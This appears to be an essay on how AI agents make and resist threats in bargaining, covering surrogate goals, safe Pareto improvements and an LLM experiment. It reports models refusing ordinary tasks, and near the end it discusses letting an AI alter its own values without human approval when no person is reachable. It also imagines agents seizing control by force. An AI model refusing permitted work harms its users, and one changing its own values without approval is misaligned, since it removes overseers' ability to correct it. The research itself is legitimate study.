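| What the reviewer cancels | Extra penalty a late seller can expect | Monthly loss to both companies from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 0.60 |
| Half of all suspensions, at random | 4.5 | 0.30 |
| 80% of false alarms, 2% of correct suspensions | 9.2 | 0.12 |
| 80% of false alarms, 20% of correct suspensions | 7.5 | 0.12 |
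| 80% of false alarms, 60% of correct suspensions | 3.7 | Threat fails |

Review makes the threat stronger only if the reviewer rarely excuses a real delay. A late delivery sets off the alarm 19 times as often as a punctual one, so cancelling 1 per cent of correct suspensions weakens the threat as much as cancelling 19 per cent of mistaken ones strengthens it. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* argues similarly that convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty don't weaken deterrence equally, because innocent people are less likely to come before a court.

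But a somewhat weaker threat can be worthwhile. The reviewer in the fourth row excuses one late seller in five but cuts the losses from false alarms by four-fifths. A late seller still expects to lose 7.5 to gain 4. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) reach a related conclusion about criminal trials, where wrongful convictions cost society more than wrongful acquittals because punishment itself is expensive.

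These figures assume that the seller knows roughly how often the reviewer cancels suspensions, and that the reviewer considers only whether the delivery was late. A manager who considers whether the suspension is worth the 2 it costs the buyer will cancel every time. In that case the usual objection holds, and the power to override destroys the threat's credibility. The same happens if the manager can accept a payment from the seller in return for leniency, or reasons that every alarm must be false because the threat has been working. The objection also holds if the penalty is close to the minimum. With a penalty of 4.5, cancelling one suspension in fifty at random is enough to make late delivery profitable.

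The buyer can avoid most of these problems by giving the job to someone who loses nothing when a seller is suspended, such as an outside inspector with access to the truck's location records. The buyer can also let the inspector cancel any number of suspensions on evidence that the truck arrived on time, but limit how many the inspector cancels out of mercy. If the inspector may excuse at most four late deliveries in ten, a late seller still expects to lose 5.2 more than a punctual one, even if the inspector never catches a false alarm.

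### Starting small

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations. The arrangements that lasted usually had *graduated sanctions*, with a small fine for a first offence and larger penalties for repeated or serious ones. A small fine reminds people of the rule and shows them that somebody is watching, without driving away a neighbour who made a mistake or had a bad year.

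The buyer could copy this by warning the seller after the first alarm, suspending an order only after a second alarm within six months, and clearing the seller's record after each suspension. If one in twenty punctual deliveries sets off a false alarm, a seller that is always punctual will lose an order about once every 95 months instead of once every 20.

But an agent built to maximise profit would deliver late whenever its record was clean, about one delivery in six, because the first late delivery brings only a warning. It would also spend most of its time under a warning, when any false alarm would lose it an order. Together the two companies would lose about 0.67 a month, slightly more than the 0.6 they lose with immediate suspension. Ostrom's villagers had to go on living with the neighbours they had cheated, which gave them a reason to obey that a program may lack.

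Even the first step has to cost a calculating seller more than 4.4. It could be a discount of 5 on the next order, with suspension only for sellers that refuse to pay or keep offending. A false alarm then moves money from the seller to the buyer without destroying any. But the buyer profits from false alarms and has little reason to repair its scanner, so somebody else should keep the delivery records.

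### Forgiving and apologising

Forgiveness can also stop two agents from retaliating against each other indefinitely, as a pair of tit-for-tat programs do after a mistake. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) discusses a remedy called *generous tit for tat*, which always answers cooperation with cooperation but leaves a third of defections unpunished.

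The figure of one-third comes from the usual payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. If a program forgives each defection with probability *f*, an opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 in the first round and loses an average of 3(1 − *f*) in the next. Defecting once is therefore unprofitable if 3(1 − *f*) is more than 2, which means *f* has to be below one-third. An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the program forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4*f*. This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if *f* is below one-half. The program can therefore forgive just under a third of defections without making either strategy more profitable than cooperating.

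For other payoffs, write *T* for defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone. The limit on *f* is then the smaller of

1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

With generosity of one-third, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one of the programs forgives. If each program gets one move in a hundred wrong, they average about 2.97 points each a round, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit for tat. The philosopher Patrick Grim found that still more generous programs did well when each played only against its neighbours. In the supplier example, forgiving at random means cancelling suspensions at random, so the buyer's limit is 55 per cent.

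Players using *contrite tit for tat* repair mistakes by keeping track of who is in good standing. A player that defects without provocation loses good standing and regains it by cooperating in the next round while the other player retaliates. The retaliation doesn't count as a new offence, so both players then go back to cooperating. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that this works when a player makes the wrong move but not when a player misreads the other's move. If one player wrongly believes that the other is in bad standing, the two retaliate against each other as ordinary tit-for-tat players do.

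A contrite seller whose truck breaks down knows that it was late, so it accepts the suspension and delivers on time the following month. But if the scanner misreads a punctual delivery, the seller believes it did nothing wrong and treats the suspension as an attack. Contrition can therefore deal with accidents, but false alarms require generosity or better records. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found in computer tournaments that generosity works well against players that haven't adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players that have. So an agent that deals with unfamiliar companies would do better to be generous.

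*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies games in which players take turns. The most successful strategy retaliates once after a defection and then tries to cooperate again, even if the other player has defected a second time. But opponents can exploit this strategy if cooperation isn't valuable enough, and it fails when most of the population are exploiters.

### Refusing some unfair offers

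An agent can discourage a commitment race by refusing locked-in demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. The same rule, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, also works for ordinary greedy offers. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, and one proposes to keep 7 and give the other 3. If the responder thinks 5 each is fair, it accepts with a probability just under 5/7, so the proposer gets slightly less than 5 on average. The responder still gets about 2.1 on average, but would get nothing if it refused outright.

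In general, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below the proposer's fair share divided by what the proposer wants to keep. The gap below that ratio should widen a little as demands grow, so that a greedier proposer always does worse. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends the rule to threats. When the buyer demands a discount of 3, it gains 3 if the seller agrees and loses 2 if the seller refuses and the buyer suspends the order. The seller can therefore give in to just under 40 per cent of such demands without making them profitable. This works only if the buyer really does punish refusals, because a bluffing buyer loses nothing when the seller refuses and so profits from bluffing if the seller gives in even occasionally.

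The rule is meant for agents who honestly disagree about what is fair. The next table assumes that each agent thinks it deserves more than half, asks for that much when proposing, and applies the rule when responding. The last column shows an alternative from the discussion of Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Under this alternative, each agent takes only the share the other thinks it deserves, and they leave the rest unused.

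| Share of 10 that each agent thinks it deserves | How often they reach a deal | Average loss from refusals | Amount left unused in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 82% | 1.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 67% | 3.3 | 2 |
| 7 | 43% | 5.7 | 4 |
| 8 | 25% | 7.5 | 6 |

Both methods waste fairly little in small disagreements and a lot in large ones. The alternative always wastes less, but the agents need something they can leave unused, such as hours on a shared machine. Commenters on the 2013 post also noticed that it doesn't deter an agent from cutting the other's share out of spite, because the agent's own share stays the same. Yudkowsky's version deals with this by requiring that an agent get less the more it skews the bargain in its own favour.

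A larger problem is that the rule protects whatever share the responder claims, fair or not. A responder that claims to deserve 8 can apply the same formula, and a proposer that cares only about money will offer it 8. In *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum*, a discussion from July 2026, several participants conclude that the idea of fairness has to come from outside the game. Without a shared standard, such as an earlier contract or a market price, a responder can use calibrated refusal for extortion.

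The rule also assumes there is only one offer. If a refused proposer can come back with an equal split, it can first ask for 9, which the responder accepts just under five times in nine, and settle for 5 if refused. It then gets about 7.2 on average. The responder could refuse to hear a second offer, but it would then miss offers that improve for good reasons, such as new information about costs. One suggestion in the discussion of the 2024 post on giving in to threats is to reject every early offer and apply the rule only to the last one, but the responder then has to recognise which offer is last.

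Finally, the other side needs to know that the random draw is fair. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer told a boss that an average performance rating would mean a 90 per cent chance of staying in the job. The rating was average, and the writer rolled a ten-sided die in private, got a 6 and stayed. The boss had to take the roll on trust. Two AI agents could do better by each contributing a sealed random number and opening both after the offer, so that neither controls the result.

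### Making compliance safe

Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance also follows from the formula, because the penalty stops deterring as *a* approaches *h*. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book about efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons, describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps that make a threat more believable and more severe can also make the target doubt that giving in will bring relief.

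The WannaCry attack of 2017 is an extreme case of victims having little reason to expect that paying would undo the harm. Hackers linked to North Korea encrypted the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to restore each one. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid, even though the harm had already happened and nobody doubted it. Distrust may not explain all of the refusals, since some victims presumably had backups.

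The book identifies several reasons why even a sincere threatener may fail to reassure its target that complying will avert punishment. One is that the threatener has attached the same punishment to several demands. South African leaders refused to sign the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. Suppose the buyer threatens to suspend the next order over late deliveries and also over a price dispute. If the seller thinks the price dispute alone creates a 60 per cent chance of suspension, delivering on time lowers that risk by only 35 percentage points, from 95 to 60 per cent. Being late then adds 3.5 in expected penalties but gains the seller 4. The buyer should attach a separate penalty to each demand and lift each one independently.

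The target may fear that someone else will punish it. If the buyer's purchasing agent promises to continue the orders but the buyer's finance agent can still block them, the seller needs an assurance that binds both agents. The target may also fear what its concession will reveal. In the negotiations that led Libya to give up its weapons programmes in 2003, American and British officials privately shared what they already knew, which made those facts less dangerous for Libya to admit. A buyer that asks a seller to explain its delays could likewise promise not to use the explanation to make new demands.

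The need for assurance therefore limits how irrevocable a punishment should be. The buyer wants a punishment that nobody can call off to spare a late seller, but the seller wants to know that it will be lifted once the seller has complied. An automatic system can provide both if its designer writes the conditions for lifting the punishment into the same program as the trigger. The book cites research on the International Criminal Court which found that attacks on civilians fell after the court indicted people linked to an armed group, then returned to their earlier level if the indictments stayed in place. When the target can no longer put right what it did, such as last month's late delivery, the punishment can have a fixed end instead, such as the loss of only one order.

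### Expiry dates and limits on authority

A threat can also remain in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. The seller's costs can change, the detector can get worse, and the original estimate of how many sellers would respond can prove wrong. An expiry date prompts the principal to review the policy. But if the threat lapses at the end of June, a seller may hold back a June delivery until July. The threat should therefore still cover any delivery due by the expiry date, however late it arrives. If the principal usually renews the policy, the seller can't be sure which month is the last, so the threat is less likely to unravel backward from the final month.

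An automatic limit on suspensions can contain a fault in the buyer's system. With a thousand contracts and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the system would suspend about fifty punctual sellers a month. A sudden jump to several hundred probably means something has broken. The system could stop after a hundred suspensions and wait for a person to investigate. It should hold the remaining cases for review, because if it cancelled them, a seller that expected hundreds of others to be late would face only a small chance of suspension and would be late too.

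A principal should also decide which threats its agent may make without asking. Companies that let agents buy software already set rules for which purchases need a person's approval, and a threat can cost more than a purchase. An agent could reasonably be allowed to impose penalties already in the contract, up to a fixed amount per seller and a fixed total across all sellers. The total matters because the principal loses 2 each time a seller defies a threat, even if the threat looked cheap when the agent made it. The agent should need consent to threaten anything that would end a relationship, disclose information, harm a third party or lock up money irreversibly.

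Requiring the principal's consent just before the punishment weakens the threat, because the principal will look at the extra loss of 2 and usually refuse. If the agent asks before it makes the threat, the principal can weigh the whole policy while deterrence is still possible and approve the punishment in advance, subject to a review of the evidence. The agent can also show the seller the limits of its authority, so that the seller knows which threats the principal has already approved.

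## Can a threat keep its force if carrying it out does no harm?

A threat works because the target wants to avoid the punishment. An AI agent can want to avoid a punishment that does its principal no harm, because it can have goals that its principal doesn't share. A *surrogate goal* is a goal that a principal adds to an agent so that other parties will threaten that goal instead of something the principal values. The agent gives in to these threats as readily as it would to harmful ones. If it refuses and the threatener follows through, the principal loses nothing.

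In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn $100 instead. Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, and the advertisements would cost him $400.

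| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to either threat | +$300 | −$300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −$100 | −$400 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns the money | −$100 | $0 |

If the agent gives in 60 per cent of the time and Alice always follows through when it refuses, she gains $140 on average from either threat. Bob loses $340 on average if she threatens him with advertisements, but only $180 if she threatens to burn money. The difference comes entirely from the cases in which the agent refuses. Both threats are equally hard for Alice to make credible, because she would lose $100 by following through on either.

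Alice gains equally from either threat, so she might still choose the harmful one. Bob could make his agent less likely to give in to threats of advertisements, but that would change how it bargains with anyone who hasn't noticed the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the threatener. For example, the agent might respond to Alice burning $100 as it would to her spending $101 on advertisements.

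According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 while working at the centre. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls the added goal a "honeypot". Building an agent that never gives in would be a simpler defence, but unlike a surrogate goal, it would leave Alice worse off, so she might resist it or try to commit first.

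In the supplier example, the seller could build an agent that tries as hard to prevent the buyer from burning 2 of its own money as to avoid losing an order worth 10. The buyer could then threaten to burn 2 instead of suspending the order. A false alarm would cost the two companies 2 instead of 12, so with one false alarm in every twenty punctual deliveries, their combined loss would fall from 0.6 a month to 0.1. But this works only if the agent controls the deliveries, because a manager who could overrule it would ship late to gain the 4 and let the buyer burn its money.

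### An experiment with language models

The same study tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its online directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

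The researchers had to adjust the models' normal behaviour before testing them. Some models never gave in to threats, which would have made it trivial to treat both kinds alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final instructions therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore harmless ones.

The researchers then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

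- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 further on surrogate threats, using answers that matched how often it gave in to the corresponding ordinary threats. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- **Three steps.** A program asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the program asked the model to rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each request started a new conversation.
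- **Three steps with trained translation.** This was the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its conversation shows that the threat is harmless. With three steps, the model that decides how to respond receives only the ordinary threat.

To measure success, the researchers compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios. For example, if a model gave in to an ordinary threat 60 per cent of the time and to its surrogate 50 per cent, the squared difference would be 0.01. They estimated each rate from 20 answers and corrected the result for sampling error.

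| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in decisions about burning money when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much the worst | Slightly over 5 percentage points, or over 10 if the model couldn't reason first |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps, with or without trained translation | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

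The last column comes from another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend his money protecting other people's cash, so smaller changes are better. The percentages are rough conversions from squared differences.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and generally didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless ones. Prompting did poorly on the first test and inconsistently on the second. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. The other methods had little or no effect on those scores. The researchers favoured the three-step method because it had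 the fewest side effects, but GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

Although the paper appeared in April 2026, the models it tested are much older. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models might follow the simple prompt better, so the ranking of methods may not hold for them. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent might respond to a threat of hostile advertising by planning its own advertisements. It's less clear what the equivalent response to a threat of burning money would be. The experiment also didn't include a live threatener, so it doesn't show whether Alice would accept the new target.

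### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army or only a political leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each representative does better by sending the army, whatever the other does.

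The parliaments can improve on this by instructing both representatives not to send an army and to treat rival demands by the two leaders as if they were as bad as a war.

| | With armies | What the representatives pursue under the new instruction | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
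| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The parliaments don't need to know how often this will happen. If each representative independently demands the desert a quarter of the time, the new instruction gains each country 0.25 on average, and if both always demand it, the gain is 4.

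Oesterheld and Conitzer's result assumes that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if representatives become bolder when they know that no war will follow. The three-step method guards against a similar problem by hiding from the model that a threat is harmless.

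Each parliament also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise, the other country could send an army against an unarmed leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other can support any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, if each side would have got at least what it could secure on its own without the improvement. They also found games in which only one side has to change its agent's goals, as Bob does.

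### Schemes that leave goals alone

It can be hard to prove that a representative has an altered goal, especially if the representative is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. If both only announce a claim, each gets 2. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the country that sends its navy gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each loses 10.

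Under the scheme, each country privately writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They reveal their papers at the same time and follow an agreed rule. For example, if only one country has written "navy", a lottery gives it a two-thirds chance of controlling the whole seaway and gives the other country a one-third chance. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1, so on average the country that wrote "navy" gets 5 and the other gets 2, instead of 5 and 0.

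The rule changes every original payoff *v* to 0.6*v* + 2. This preserves the countries' reasons for choosing one word over the other and leaves neither worse off. Under this formula, each country should average −4 when both write "navy", which they can arrange by tossing a coin to decide whether to fight or share the seaway. The paper gives −5.5 for this case, but that doesn't match its own formula. The result must still be bad for both countries when both write "navy", because the scheme doesn't change anyone's goals. If it were harmless, both would have more reason to write "navy".

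The loss can instead be a payment to somebody else. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this idea to a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 9 and every other result gives them 6 in total. The drivers choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper but never actually crash. Payments afterwards leave each driver with what those choices would have given them in the original game. If both choose "dare", an outside investor receives the 6 that the drivers earned by avoiding the crash plus 9 from each of them, for a total of 24.

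The drivers sell an investor the right to this money before they play. If each chooses "dare" one time in six, they crash on paper once in 36 games, and the right is worth two-thirds of a unit. They split the price and still have the same reasons to swerve. The investor must be unable to influence their choices, and the drivers shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because it could reveal what the investor expects them to do.

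### Fighting only in a model

In *simulated conflict*, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. For example, they could hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the disputed territory equals its chance of winning it by force. DiGiovanni names single combat as an imperfect historical precedent.

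Suppose two sides are dividing territory worth 100. In a war, each would lose 60 by fighting and have an even chance of winning all the territory, so each would get −10 on average. If they instead simulated the war with a lottery at the same odds, each would get 50 on average. Now suppose one side demands 60. Its opponent would accept the remaining 40 to avoid a real war, but would prefer the lottery to 40. Replacing war with a simulation could therefore cause more disagreements. To prevent this, both sides have to commit to bargaining as if failure would still leave them with −10. They also need to agree on the odds, which may be hard if each expects to win.

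The substitute doesn't have to be harmless. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are bargaining over the values of an AI that will succeed them. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under the improved arrangement, both make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each tries to take over by force without using the device. That could still be terrible, but both prefer it to the device going off.

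### Would each side choose this on its own?

All parties may benefit if they all adopt a scheme, but each may hesitate to go first. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when agents that can read each other's code would adopt one independently. In its main example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

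Each assistant can run a *renegotiation program*, which starts with the demand the assistant would have made anyway. If the demands clash and both assistants run such programs, each proposes a better outcome. If the proposals match, they adopt that outcome. Otherwise, they keep their original demands. Two stubborn assistants that both propose the third slot would get 1 each instead of nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate never lowers an agent's expected payoff if the agent is certain that others won't punish it for that willingness. This condition means that, unless the two agents agree on an improvement, the other agent must treat a renegotiating agent exactly as it would treat one that only makes the original demand. They also assume that an agent renegotiates if it expects to do equally well either way.

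The two agents could still propose different improvements, so each program can list the outcomes it would accept and adjust the list after reading the other program. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about punishment, the researchers found that each agent would want to list enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least what it would get from the *efficient* outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

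In the territorial dispute, one efficient outcome gives everything to the other side, so the minimum is 0. The guarantee would replace a war that leaves each side with −10, but it wouldn't secure either side the 50 it could get from the lottery. An agent might not want to guarantee its opponent more, because an opponent assured of more than it would get by surrendering completely would have a reason to hold out.

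This guarantee needs to be fixed because, as DiGiovanni now says, the program behind it offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents that don't do this, but he hasn't yet confirmed that the proof works with that change. The results also assume that agents commit at the same time and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents.

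### Doubtful goals and bolder demands

Alice has good reason to suspect that Bob is bluffing about his agent's surrogate goal, because he would like her to threaten to burn money and his agent to ignore her. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent is only pretending to care about the money being burned. Her chance of success with the surrogate threat then falls from 60 to 54 per cent. To do as well as she would with the advertisements, she could risk burning at most about $47.

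Bob can compensate Alice for the risk that the surrogate goal is a pretence by making his agent respond to $47 burned as it would to $100 spent on advertisements. DiGiovanni proposes this kind of adjustment for cases where the surrogate goal isn't perfectly credible. But if Alice thinks the chance of pretence is above about 22 per cent, she will prefer to threaten advertisements even if burning the money would cost her nothing. And if she is certain the goal is real, the adjustment raises her average gain from a threat from $140 to $161, so people who previously didn't find threats worthwhile might start making them.

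Baumann wanted surrogate goals to leave threats no more attractive than before. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) explains that it is hard to do this while also drawing threats to the new target, because the threatener knows more about what carrying them out would cost. For example, the advertisements might win Alice $30 worth of new customers, so they would really cost her only $70. She would then prefer them to the surrogate threat of burning $100. If Bob lowers the price of the surrogate threat to $70 to attract her, he also makes threats cheaper for people who would gain no customers from advertising. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information among the main obstacles.

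A threat can also lose its force if the target's principal becomes bolder. Once the seller knows that punishment only burns the buyer's money, it has a reason to build an agent that delivers late more often. The buyer, expecting this, may refuse to use the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni's agenda discusses two possible standards for reassuring the other side:

- *Participation independence* means that an agent demands the same whether or not the other side joins the scheme.
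- *Foreknowledge independence* means that it also demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join.

An agent that demands 60 per cent from everybody meets the first standard, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that the other side wouldn't join. Researchers disagree about whether the second standard is necessary. If it is, the seller should first give its agent the surrogate goal and then let the agent decide how hard to bargain, because an agent with that goal has a reason to be careful, while a manager who knows the punishment is harmless does not.

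Another problem is that parties outside the scheme might bargain harder against agents known to use it. DiGiovanni proposes offering the safer fallback only to parties that don't do this, so anyone who bargained harder would lose the protection that made it seem safe. This works if agents can examine each other in detail, but an outsider might bargain harder against every agent that uses such schemes, without checking what each one offers.

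The parties may also favour different schemes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several kinds on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three options per player to nine. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements considerably more common and valuable, especially when the players first chose on paper. But payments also tended to make agreeing on an improvement harder, since players who can pay each other can argue about how to divide the gains. Schemes that changed the representatives' goals generally made bargaining easier.

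Developers could also rule these schemes out by accident. DiGiovanni considers a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, which is usually a sensible precaution. If a conflict left nobody able to give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a person. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would prevent safe improvements later. So far, it has found the models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.
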